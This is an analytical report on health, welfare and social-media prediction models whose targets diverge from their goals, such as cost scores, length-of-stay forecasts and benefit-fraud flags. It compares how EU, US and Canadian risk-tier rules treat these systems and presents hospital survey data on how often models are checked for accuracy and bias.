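Retraining on the results can increase this pressure over time. In an earlier example, eight of ten similar patients needed 14 days in a nursing home and two needed 29, so an accurate forecast was the average, 17 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and those two patients leave, the average recorded stay falls to 14.6 days, and a model retrained on these stays will predict 14.6. If the insurer stops paying then, the next model will predict 14.1. The forecasts approach 14 days although the patients' needs have not changed. It is not publicly known whether naviHealth retrained its tool on stays that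 its staff had shortened.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also cause harm that makes it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited and kept it for those who did not.

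With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone was treated | 60 survive six months | 40 survive six months | 0.60 |
| After, when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 60 survive six months | 20 survive six months | 0.71 |

The policy has caused 20 more deaths within six months. It has also widened the gap between the two groups, so the model now ranks patients better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model's ranking accuracy will stay the same or rise whenever a treatment helps everyone to some degree and a hospital that used to treat everyone withholds it from patients with a poor forecast.

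A model's accuracy can also fall when the model does good. If a clinic phones the patients most likely to miss appointments and the calls work, those patients' attendance will become more like everyone else's, and the model's ranking accuracy will fall. A manager who looked only at ranking accuracy might keep the harmful radiotherapy policy and cancel the useful phone calls.

Calibration is more informative here, but both harm and benefit can spoil it. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did, so a check would show that it was no longer calibrated. Successful phone calls would also spoil calibration, because fewer patients would miss their visits than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then it has changed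 nobody's treatment, or only treatment that made no difference to the outcome. A hospital that wants a calibrated model to improve outcomes should therefore expect it to lose calibration.

These proofs cover a simple situation with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. None of the five cases fits it exactly. But the proofs do show that good accuracy after a system goes into use is not enough to show that the system is safe.

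Self-fulfilling predictions can also stop an organisation from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood, to anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If this rule excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the technology later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital will not find out because it no longer treats them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can block learning even when it does not change the outcome. Some of the untreated patients would have died anyway, but nobody can tell which ones.

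### What a new target can and cannot repair

Changing the target works best against unequal measurement, as Optum and the researchers found when they added health to the target of the cost score. The new target can have its own bias, so it needs checking too. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) warn in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* that removing racial bias from one measure of health may not remove it from others.

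They recommend estimating health, which nobody observes directly, from several imperfect measures, such as costs, chronic conditions and high blood pressure. They tested this on the data that Obermeyer's team had released. Adjusting a cost prediction for race reduced the gap in chronic conditions only slightly, while combining several measures reduced it substantially. The method assumes that the measures are linked only through the patient's true health. That is doubtful for patients who rarely see a doctor, because seeing a doctor less often leads to both lower costs and fewer diagnoses. Combining measures helps most when some of them do not depend on access to care.

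Changing what a model predicts helps less when the harm comes from the action taken on the prediction. A clinic that double-books patients who are likely to miss a visit is already predicting what it wants to know, so it has to change what it does with the forecast.

A better target also does not give people a way to correct mistakes. Dutch parents could not find out what was wrong with their applications. Some nursing-home patients won an appeal and received another denial within days. A better model would have made fewer mistakes, but the people affected would have had just as much trouble getting them corrected.

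### Whether the policy or the prediction was to blame

Some people would conclude that the predictions did not cause the harm, and that an organisation should predict as accurately as it can and then choose a fair policy for using the predictions. A forecast of length of stay is harmless if a family uses it to order a wheelchair ramp. The Dutch authorities began their harsh enforcement two years before they had a risk model, and Britain's model for benefit advances predicts something similar to the Dutch one, with much milder consequences.

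Research on bail gives this view some support. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that jail is already known to prevent missed court dates, since a jailed defendant cannot abscond. The judge lacks only a good forecast of who would abscond if released, so a better forecast can directly improve decisions. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues go further with an economic model in which, under certain conditions, algorithms always reduce discrimination compared with leaving every decision to people. They offer the model as a baseline and say that anyone who reaches a different conclusion must change at least one of its assumptions.

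The five cases suggest that it is often wrong to assume that the people at highest risk benefit most, or that choosing a target is a purely technical decision. Unlike bail, care management has an effect that varies from patient to patient, so the patients at highest risk may not be the ones it helps most. Choosing a target is also partly a policy decision. A hospital that ranks patients by cost has decided to put expensive patients ahead of sicker patients who cost less, even if no one there discussed it.

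Predictions are hard to separate in practice from the actions that follow them. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a prediction is itself a change of policy, because it changes what staff do. They cite a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, which raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts suggested little or no effect. Such results depend on the help that follows a warning as well as on its accuracy. Other reforms can also make a prediction's effect hard to isolate. Some American jail populations fell after courts began to use risk scores, but prosecutors were changing their practices at the same time.

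The single change that would have prevented most of the harm differs between cases. In the cost case, changing the target alone removed most of the measured disparity. In the appointment case, the action needed to change, because clinics can use the same scores to choose which patients to phone. For nursing-home patients, keeping the forecast out of coverage reviews and staff targets would probably have prevented more harm than improving the forecast, because no database records how long patients needed to stay. The Dutch model should not have used nationality, but the punishment caused most of the harm. If the authorities had kept paying the parents the model selected and written to ask for the missing signature, a bad prediction would have done most families very little harm.

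## Where risk tiers place these systems

Legislators and regulators may decide how closely to check a prediction system by its sector, its maker's intended use, how much it affects people, or who runs it. None of the rules described here sets a tier by comparing the prediction target with the intended goal. Under the European Union's AI Act, a welfare model like the Dutch one would be high-risk, while appointment scheduling and feed ranking would not. The cost score and the length-of-stay forecast could be high-risk or not, depending largely on who uses them.

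### The European list of high-risk uses

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's online summary, *AI Act*. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Companies whose systems pose limited risk mainly have to be open about them, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Systems with minimal or no risk are unregulated, according to the European Parliament's guide, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

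A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs outside safety approval, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The list is exhaustive, so a use that is missing from it stays out however much harm it does, unless the Commission formally adds it. Point 5 of the list, on essential services, is the part closest to the five cases. It covers:

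- public authorities' decisions on who can get, keep or must repay essential benefits and services, including healthcare
- credit scoring, except to detect financial fraud
- risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance
- sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and emergency triage of patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, explain how to apply the list and give many examples. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expected a final version before the high-risk duties begin, but none seems to have appeared yet.

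Under the draft, a system's tier depends on its intended purpose, as its provider defines it. Having a person make the final decision does not change that purpose, so it does not take a system off the high-risk list. Optum, UnitedHealth and DWP all defended their systems by pointing to the professionals who made the decisions. That defence would not be enough to keep them out of the high-risk tier in the EU.

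When a system's tier depends on its stated purpose, a wrong target is unlikely to affect the tier. A hospital system meant to find patients with complex health needs will be in the same tier whether its model predicts total cost, avoidable cost or the number of chronic conditions, although these targets select quite different patients.

### Benefit checks in the high tier

The welfare case is the easiest to place. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that checks benefit applications for irregularities, inaccuracies or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. A caseworker then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The example closely matches both the Dutch model and Amsterdam's Smart Check.

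The Commission counts childcare and family benefits among the essential services. Its exclusion for tax remission would not have covered the Dutch childcare scheme, because the tax officials who ran it were paying a benefit, not forgiving a tax. DWP's use of its model for benefit advances is hard to distinguish from the Commission's example, but the Act does not govern it because Britain is outside the EU.

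The exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to credit scoring, so a welfare agency cannot avoid the high-risk tier by calling its model a fraud detector. The drafters seem to have recognised here that a score can hurt people even when it only prompts a check.

### Health systems on both sides of the line

The Commission treats a model that predicts a group's annual medical cost as high-risk if an insurer uses it to set premiums. The insurance part of the high-risk list does not cover a hospital that uses predicted cost to select patients for a care programme, because the hospital is not pricing insurance. Models with the same prediction target can therefore be in different tiers.

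The hospital's system could still be high-risk under the rules for public services. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that a local authority uses to distribute limited hours of home care among eligible people. That system is high-risk because it influences access to care. The Commission excludes from this category a system that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided that nobody uses the results to "prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access". The American hospital used its cost score to influence access to care.

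This listing would apply to a European hospital only if the hospital were a public authority or acted on behalf of one. The Commission suggests following a court definition of public authority that covers bodies within the public administration and some others that have special legal powers to provide public services. A private hospital using the same software on similar patients could fall outside the list.

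Systems that predict length of stay raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's draft, the emergency category excludes a system that estimates healing time to manage hospital rooms and beds, and the insurance category excludes claims management, "even though their outcome might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance". Checking whether a patient still qualifies for paid nursing-home care looks much like claims management. A patient's lawyer could reply that the Commission's definition of risk assessment includes evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to deny or revoke cover. The draft does not settle whether that definition covers these checks.

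The public-services category could apply if a private insurer managed such care on behalf of a public authority, much as Medicare Advantage plans do in the United States. A European equivalent of nH Predict could therefore be listed as high-risk in a public scheme but not in a private one.

The provider's description of a system also affects its risk tier. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is for planning care. A European provider could describe a similar tool the same way, even if its customers used the predicted date to schedule coverage reviews. Regulators can re-examine a classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but someone first has to give them a reason to investigate.

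The case for treating a clinic's no-show model as high-risk is weak. The Commission places appointment scheduling outside the emergency category because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". The Commission does count effects on timing when an agency prioritises applications for unemployment support, and a public clinic's scheduler also affects when patients get care. But the agency's system assesses applications for a benefit, whereas a no-show model assesses whether someone will turn up.

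### Social media feeds

Annex III does not list feed ranking. It lists systems intended to influence elections, but a company that ranks posts by predicted engagement can say that its purpose is to hold users' attention, and an effect on users' politics would not by itself change that purpose.

A different law, the Digital Services Act, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and X, so the tier depends on reach. These companies must assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, create for society, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) makes this assessment the starting point for examining AI within such platforms.

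Size is a sensible basis for a tier when the harm comes from the number of predictions. A size-based tier could also expose a wrong target, since a company required to examine how its feed affects public debate may notice that the feed rewards angry replies. But a smaller platform that uses the same formula has fewer duties.

### Exemptions and the profiling exception

A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if the system meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3) of the Act:

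- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing files.

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. Meeting one is enough, and there is no separate test of whether the system might cause serious harm. But the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. It says that scoring or ranking files is unlikely to be a narrow procedural task, and that a recommendation about a particular case is not a preparatory task.

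Systems that profile people can never use these exemptions. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A risk score about a person almost always involves profiling. An agency therefore usually cannot take the most obvious route to a lower tier, which is to call its scoring system a preparatory step before the real decision.

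The Commission suggests that using software to find incomplete forms and return them to applicants could qualify as a narrow procedural task. In the Dutch childcare scheme, software that noticed a missing signature and asked the parent to add it might therefore be exempt. If an agency instead used the missing signature to help predict which parents were likely to be dishonest, it would be profiling them, and the system would stay in the high tier.

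The Annex III list therefore mostly determines whether a system that scores people is in the high-risk tier. The exemptions cannot remove a listed system from that tier, and they are irrelevant to unlisted systems.

### What each European tier requires

Providers of high-risk systems have some duties that could expose a wrong target. Article 10 of the Act requires them to consider their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to requiring them to think about construct validity. The technical documentation must also explain what the system is designed to optimise for. A regulator could compare that explanation with the system's stated purpose and ask, for example, why a tool meant to find sick patients predicts their medical costs.

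However, the Act does not prescribe a test for such a mismatch. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that recent regulation does not define at all how to do this in practice. A provider could therefore test for bias using only the proxy.

The provider of an exempted system must still write down the reasons for the exemption before selling the system or putting it into service, and must register it in an EU database. The written assessment should cover the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which exemption applies and why the system does not involve profiling. None of these items requires the provider to name or defend the prediction target.

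Systems that were never on the list do not need this assessment. Their providers and users must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, and some must tell people that they are dealing with AI. These duties would do little to help a clinic notice that its scheduler makes Black patients wait longer.

The 2026 regulation does remove one obstacle to checking low-tier systems. According to the ninth recital in its explanatory introduction, biases can also arise in systems that are not high-risk. The regulation therefore allows providers and users of these systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Obermeyer's team could not have found the gap in the cost score without data on race. But the regulation only permits this use of sensitive data, so an organisation that sees no reason to look for bias can ignore the provision.

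### Later dates for the high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the regulation delayed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay happened mainly because national authorities and technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one of the planned standards, on quality management, and were still working on the others. The ban on social scoring and the Act's other early prohibitions already apply, but a European agency with a model like the Dutch one does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

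The European Commission adds that systems that financial institutions put into service before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This could discourage an institution from replacing a bad prediction target, because the replacement might count as a significant change and bring duties that the institution could avoid by keeping the old model.

### Administrative software in US device law

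The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress narrowed this authority in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes software intended for "administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a device (21 U.S.C. 360j(o)(1)(A)). FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software makers, reproduces the law's examples, several of which are close to the three health cases.

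The list includes "appointment schedules", so the exclusion clearly covers ordinary scheduling software. It also seems to cover a no-show model that only helps fill those schedules.

The cost score matches two examples. One is "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness". Impact Pro used past insurance claims to predict spending, which largely reflects how much care patients use. The other is "population health management", a common name for programmes that sort patients by need and offer extra help to some of them. A care-management tool fits the ordinary meaning of that term, even though Optum's marketing might complicate the classification. A tool marketed as identifying illness is closer to a device than one marketed as forecasting bills.

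The exclusion fits nH Predict less well. The tool forecast how long patients would use a service, but coordinators also entered facts about daily life that are not in claims data. An insurer's subsidiary ran it, whereas the law refers to supporting a healthcare facility. The phrase "determination of health benefit eligibility" is closest to patients' complaints, but UnitedHealth denies that the tool determined anyone's eligibility. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the tool may not be a device, because a forecast for planning discharge is not obviously meant to diagnose or treat disease.

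Excluded software is outside the FDA's risk tiers, so its maker has no duties under device law and doesn't have to show the FDA that the software's prediction target is suitable. Even the maker of a tongue depressor, a device in the lowest tier, must register with the FDA and list the product.

Congress asked the FDA to watch for problems. As part of this work, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) covers administrative software, but the agency can do little about problems it finds there. The same section of the law lets it bring some excluded software back under its authority if serious harm to health is reasonably likely. That power covers software for patient records, handling medical data and supporting clinical decisions, but not administrative support.

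American and European law could both discourage companies from replacing a poor target with a better one. EU law counts software intended to predict disease as a medical device, and American device law also concerns the diagnosis and prevention of disease. A company that changed its target from cost to future illness, and advertised the change, might make its product look more medical and attract closer regulation. It is unclear how often this would happen, because regulators would still consider the product's overall purpose.

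### American rules on discrimination and disclosure

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule under it that has covered "patient care decision support tools", defined as tools that support clinical decisions, since May 2025. According to its preamble, the rule excludes tools for patient scheduling, billing and fraud detection from this definition. A clinic that double-books Black patients more often could still break the general ban on discrimination, but it has no specific duty to examine its scheduling model beforehand.

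The cost score would probably be covered, since it helps to allocate care. The rule requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Optum's score used age and sex but not race, so a hospital that followed the rule might have looked for age and sex discrimination and missed the racial bias caused by the choice of label.

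A January rule from ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies health-record software, applies to developers who supply predictive tools with certified software. They must tell customers, among other things, what each tool produces, what it is for, how they trained it and how it performed in tests of validity and fairness. The duty depends on the type of software and who supplies it, not on how risky its use appears. A no-show model in Epic's software could therefore be covered even though device law excludes scheduling.

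The rule does not require developers to show that the target suits the goal. But a customer who reads that a tool predicts cost and is meant to find patients with complex needs has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these disclosures to reduce the burden on developers. This would eliminate one of the few duties that apply regardless of a system's apparent stakes.

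### Medicare's rule on length of stay

Medicare's rules for private plans address the nursing-home case more directly. Since 2024, plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that a plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but cannot end coverage based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the criteria for the care.

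This is the closest any of these rules comes to describing a proxy problem. It separates the forecast from the question of whether the patient still needs skilled care, and it applies regardless of the software's risk tier.

However, an insurer can comply with the rule by having a physician reassess each patient, while still using the forecast to help choose the review date or set staff targets, as naviHealth did. The agency proposed further safeguards on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

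### Rules that look at the effect on people

A White House budget office memo of April 2025, M-25-21, governs how US federal agencies use AI. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The assessment has to cover the system's purpose and the quality and suitability of its data, so a careful official could use it to question the choice of prediction target. Agencies must also keep an inventory of their AI uses, including those that are not high-impact.

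The words "principal basis" matter for scores that only prompt a review, because an agency could argue that it refused a benefit based on a caseworker's findings rather than the score. That argument would fail under the Commission's draft guidelines, which treat flagging itself as high-risk.

Colorado's 2024 AI law also focuses on effects, but covers private companies. In its original wording, a system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about services such as healthcare, insurance, lending or essential government services. Choosing patients for care management could qualify, while choosing a 20-minute appointment slot probably would not. Companies would have to assess high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators revisited the law repeatedly in 2025 and moved its start from February to June 2026, so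 the 2024 wording may not match what companies must do today.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government assigns risk tiers with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments complete it before using a system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The score from their answers places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels require more outside review, more human involvement and approval from more senior officials.

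The questions cover the kind of decision, the people it affects, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and the source and sensitivity of the data. One question is whether the stakes are very high. A department therefore has to judge the stakes, possibly before it has examined the target.

No question seems to be directly about whether the recorded outcome matches the intended goal. The closest ones cover the needs the system will address and how effectively it is likely to meet them. An official could raise the difference between cost and illness there, but one who hadn't thought about it might report that the model is accurate and rate it highly for effectiveness.

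Canada imposes more duties on its lowest tier than most of the other schemes do. Even for a level-one system, a department must complete and publish the assessment, check its data for unintended bias and monitor the results. These steps give outsiders something to examine, though the bias check may itself rely on the wrong target.

### The tiers compared

The table shows what decides how each scheme treats a system, and which duties remain for systems outside its strictest tier.

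| Scheme | What the treatment depends on | Duties for other systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sector and intended use, and sometimes who runs the system | Exempted systems: documentation and registration. Unlisted systems: support for staff's understanding of AI, and some duties to inform people |
| EU Digital Services Act | Type of service and number of users | General duties for platforms, without the special risk assessment and audit |
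| US device law | Intended use | None if the software is excluded |
| Section 1557 tool rule | Whether the tool supports clinical decisions | The general ban on discrimination |
| US health IT rule of 2024 | Type of software and who supplies it | None under this rule |
| Medicare Advantage rules | The decision to cover or end care | No tiers, so the same rule applies to every tool |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Effect on people and the weight of the output in the decision | Listing in the agency's inventory |
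| Colorado's law, 2024 wording | Effect on people, within listed services | Telling consumers when they are dealing with AI |
| Canada's assessment | A score based mainly on use, data and effects | Published assessment, bias checks and monitoring |

The next table classifies the five kinds of system under the main schemes, as if each law applied to them today. The EU classifications follow the Commission's draft guidelines.

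| System | EU AI Act | US device law | Section 1557 tool rule | Other relevant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost score for care management | High-risk if used for a public authority to decide access; otherwise probably unlisted | Probably excluded | Probably covered, but the duty to look for problems depends on inputs | US health IT disclosures, if a certified developer supplies it |
| No-show model for double booking | Probably unlisted | Excluded as scheduling support | Not covered | US health IT disclosures, if a certified developer supplies it |
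| Length-of-stay forecast for coverage reviews | Possibly high-risk in a public scheme; probably unlisted as private claims management | Probably not a device | Probably covered if it supports decisions about care | Medicare Advantage plans cannot end coverage on the forecast alone |
| Model that flags benefit claims | High-risk | Not a medical product | Not covered | M-25-21 or Canada's assessment, if a federal agency in that country runs it |
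| Engagement-based feed | Unlisted | Not a medical product | Not covered | EU risk assessment and audit for very large platforms |

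## Whether low-tier systems get too little scrutiny

American device law exempts most administrative software, so scrutiny of a scheduling or billing model must come mainly from the hospital that uses it. Surveys of hospitals are the best evidence on how much organisations check their models. They cover one sector in one country, and nothing comparable seems to exist for welfare agencies, insurers or social media companies.

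### How often hospitals check their models

In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong, a health-policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and four colleagues published some of the first national figures on hospitals' use of predictive models. They analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of those, 61% had used their own data to check the models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias.

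*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), found that 44% of hospitals had checked most or all of their models for bias and another 29% had checked some or a few. The 44% in the Health Affairs study therefore seems to leave out hospitals that checked only some of their models. Healthcare Dive and other outlets reported that fewer than half of hospitals test for bias, which makes hospitals sound more careless than they were.

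The brief also shows how much changed in a year. All the percentages in the table are shares of hospitals that use predictive models.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used models for billing | 36% | 61% |
| Used models for scheduling | 51% | 67% |
| Checked most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Checked most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
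| Checked some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |

The fastest-growing uses were billing, up 25 percentage points, and scheduling, up 16. Checking became more thorough over the same period, but mostly at hospitals that already did some checking. The share of hospitals that had checked at least one model for bias rose only from 73% to 74%. In 2024, another 21% did not know whether they had.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models are separate from their patient-record software. In this wider group, 32.6% of hospitals did not routinely do any of three things for most of their models: check accuracy, check for bias, or monitor the model after introducing it.

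The newest figures, from the 2025 survey, show that 53% of all hospitals used AI for scheduling and 53% used it for billing (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The 2024 figures work out at roughly 48% and 43% of all hospitals, so both uses probably kept growing, although the 2025 figures also count tools outside the record software. The paper gives no rates of checking, so it is unclear whether checking has kept up.

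### Whether hospitals check administrative models less

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to report checking their models if they used them to predict risks for inpatients than if they used them for billing or to follow up outpatients. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes their suggestion that this may reflect "a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk". The result for outpatients is just as relevant, because Optum's cost score was used to choose outpatients for extra care.

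This evidence is weaker than it looks. The survey recorded what share of its models each hospital had checked, but did not separate them by use. A hospital with eight clinical models and two administrative ones could check only the clinical ones and truthfully answer "most". The groups of hospitals also overlap heavily. Among hospitals with models, 92% predicted inpatient risks and 36% used models for billing, so at least 28% did both, which is more than three-quarters of the hospitals with billing models. The finding could mean that hospitals neglect administrative tools, but it could also mean that hospitals with certain mixes of tools are less careful in general. The press accounts of the comparison do not mention scheduling.

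The survey also cannot show whether a hospital would have noticed a wrong target. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, and equal false-positive rates across groups as an example of a bias check. All of these compare a prediction with the recorded outcome, so a hospital could have run them on the cost score and reported that it had evaluated the tool. Checks that could expose a wrong target are therefore probably rarer than any of the published rates suggest.

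Nong had earlier interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres about how they govern predictive tools. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025), Nong recalls that one centre had a standing committee that reviewed every tool, while at others a single person decided. Only four of the 13 described considering equity at all. These are large, well-funded institutions, so the typical hospital is unlikely to do more.

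### What patients are comfortable with

Patients do not seem to share the view that administrative predictions matter less. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care*, published in 2024, reports a survey of American adults in late 2021. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* gives these shares of 1,488 respondents who were fairly or very comfortable with each use:

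| Prediction | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Stroke in an emergency | 55.8% |
| Colon cancer | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for a kidney transplant | 46.5% |
| Missed appointments | 36.6% |
| Whether a patient will pay a bill | 21.6% |

People's discomfort with a prediction system is not evidence that it causes harm. They may dislike a hospital predicting whether they will pay, even if the prediction is accurate and the hospital uses it only to offer a payment plan. They may also trust clinical models more because they assume a doctor will catch mistakes.

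One result suggests that patients were thinking about what they might lose because of a prediction. People who had experienced discrimination in health care were less comfortable with the two administrative uses, predicting payment and no-shows, and with the transplant model, but not with the other three clinical models. A hospital can use a transplant, payment or no-show prediction to decide who gets something, whereas it uses a stroke or sepsis prediction mainly to find people to treat. If this explanation is right, these patients judged the tools more by their effect on access to care than by whether they were clinical or administrative.

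### How a low tier can hide a wrong target

An organisation usually chooses a system's tier by imagining a single mistake. If a model for a care programme misjudges one patient, that patient misses some extra help or gets help they did not need. Such mistakes would be minor if they were scattered at random, but a wrong target produces mistakes in the same direction for the same kinds of people, year after year. The organisation cannot take this into account when it chooses the tier, because it has not yet examined the target.

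A low tier then makes the mistake harder to discover. Obermeyer's team found the fault in the cost score by comparing it with patients' health, and a hospital has little reason to make this comparison for a tool it considers harmless. With no audit, there are no reports of harm, which managers may take as proof that the low tier was right.

In the Tradeoffs interview, Nong says that clinical tools have other protections, such as hospitals' quality-improvement staff and lawyers, the threat of malpractice claims, and the FDA, but that comparable safeguards have not developed for operations. Nong does not think the survey reveals major clinical risks, and worries more about a patient who gets five minutes with a doctor because of double booking and starts avoiding care, or one who is sent to a debt collector sooner because of a model.

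The debt example also shows how easily a billing model can have the wrong target. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who can pay but refuse to. It trains a model on whether past patients paid within 90 days. The records don't distinguish between patients who would not pay, patients who could not pay and patients who were disputing an incorrect bill. The model could predict non-payment perfectly and still send poor patients to collectors first.

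An organisation may also change how it uses a system after choosing its tier. naviHealth's forecast was useful for planning a patient's discharge, but managers also used it to set review dates and then staff targets. None of these changes required a new model. A clinic might adopt a no-show model for reminder calls and, a year later, use the same scores to double-book appointments. If the clinic reviews tools only when it buys them, nobody will reconsider the tier.

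### A worked example of expected harm

Small harms can add up when a system makes many decisions. Let n be the number of decisions a year, p the chance that the target is wrong, m the share of decisions that a wrong target would misdirect, and h the average harm of a misdirected decision. The expected harm per year is:

H = n × p × m × h

All the numbers in this example are invented. They compare a treatment model with a scheduling model in two settings.

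| | Scheduling, large health system | Scheduling, small group of clinics | Treatment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent stakes | Low | Low | High |
| Decisions a year (n) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a wrong target (p) | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share misdirected (m) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm each (h) | $20 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm a year (H) | $200,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The scheduling model's expected harm is twice the treatment model's in the large health system, but a fifth of it in the small group of clinics. The scheduling model and its apparent stakes are the same in both settings, so a tier based only on the type of use must be wrong for one of them.

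How much scrutiny a system deserves also depends on how much harm a check would prevent. Suppose an audit costs $30,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a wrong target if there is one. In its first year, it would prevent an expected $100,000 of harm in the large health system, $50,000 for the treatment model and $10,000 in the small clinics. The small clinics would therefore lose money on the audit. But a quick review that cost $3,000 and had a 20% chance of finding a wrong target would be worth doing there, because it would prevent an expected $4,000 of harm. Low-tier systems may therefore need cheaper checks, rather than a full audit or nothing.

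A less closely monitored system can cause more expected harm because its errors can last longer. If nobody noticed a wrong target in the small clinics for eight years, the expected harm would be $160,000. If closer monitoring exposed the treatment model's error after one year, the expected harm would be $100,000.

These results depend heavily on p, and nobody has measured how often targets are wrong. If p were 5% for scheduling too, the large health system's expected harm would fall to $50,000, half that of the treatment model. Critics and defenders of tiering could both be reasonable but have different guesses about p.

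The formula also treats a thousand people losing $20 each as equal to one person losing $20,000. Someone who thinks severe harms deserve extra weight can reject this and keep ranking treatment models first. But that would not justify every low ranking in the five cases, because in the Dutch and nursing-home cases people had underestimated the harm to each person, not just failed to account for how many people were affected.

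### The case for the present tiers

Famous failures are a selected sample. Reporters have a better story when a dull scheduling tool hurts people than when it works, and researchers can publish a striking disparity more easily than a null result. This could make low-tier systems seem more dangerous than they are. Selection could also hide harm, because failures in systems that nobody examines don't become famous. We can't tell from the five cases which effect is larger.

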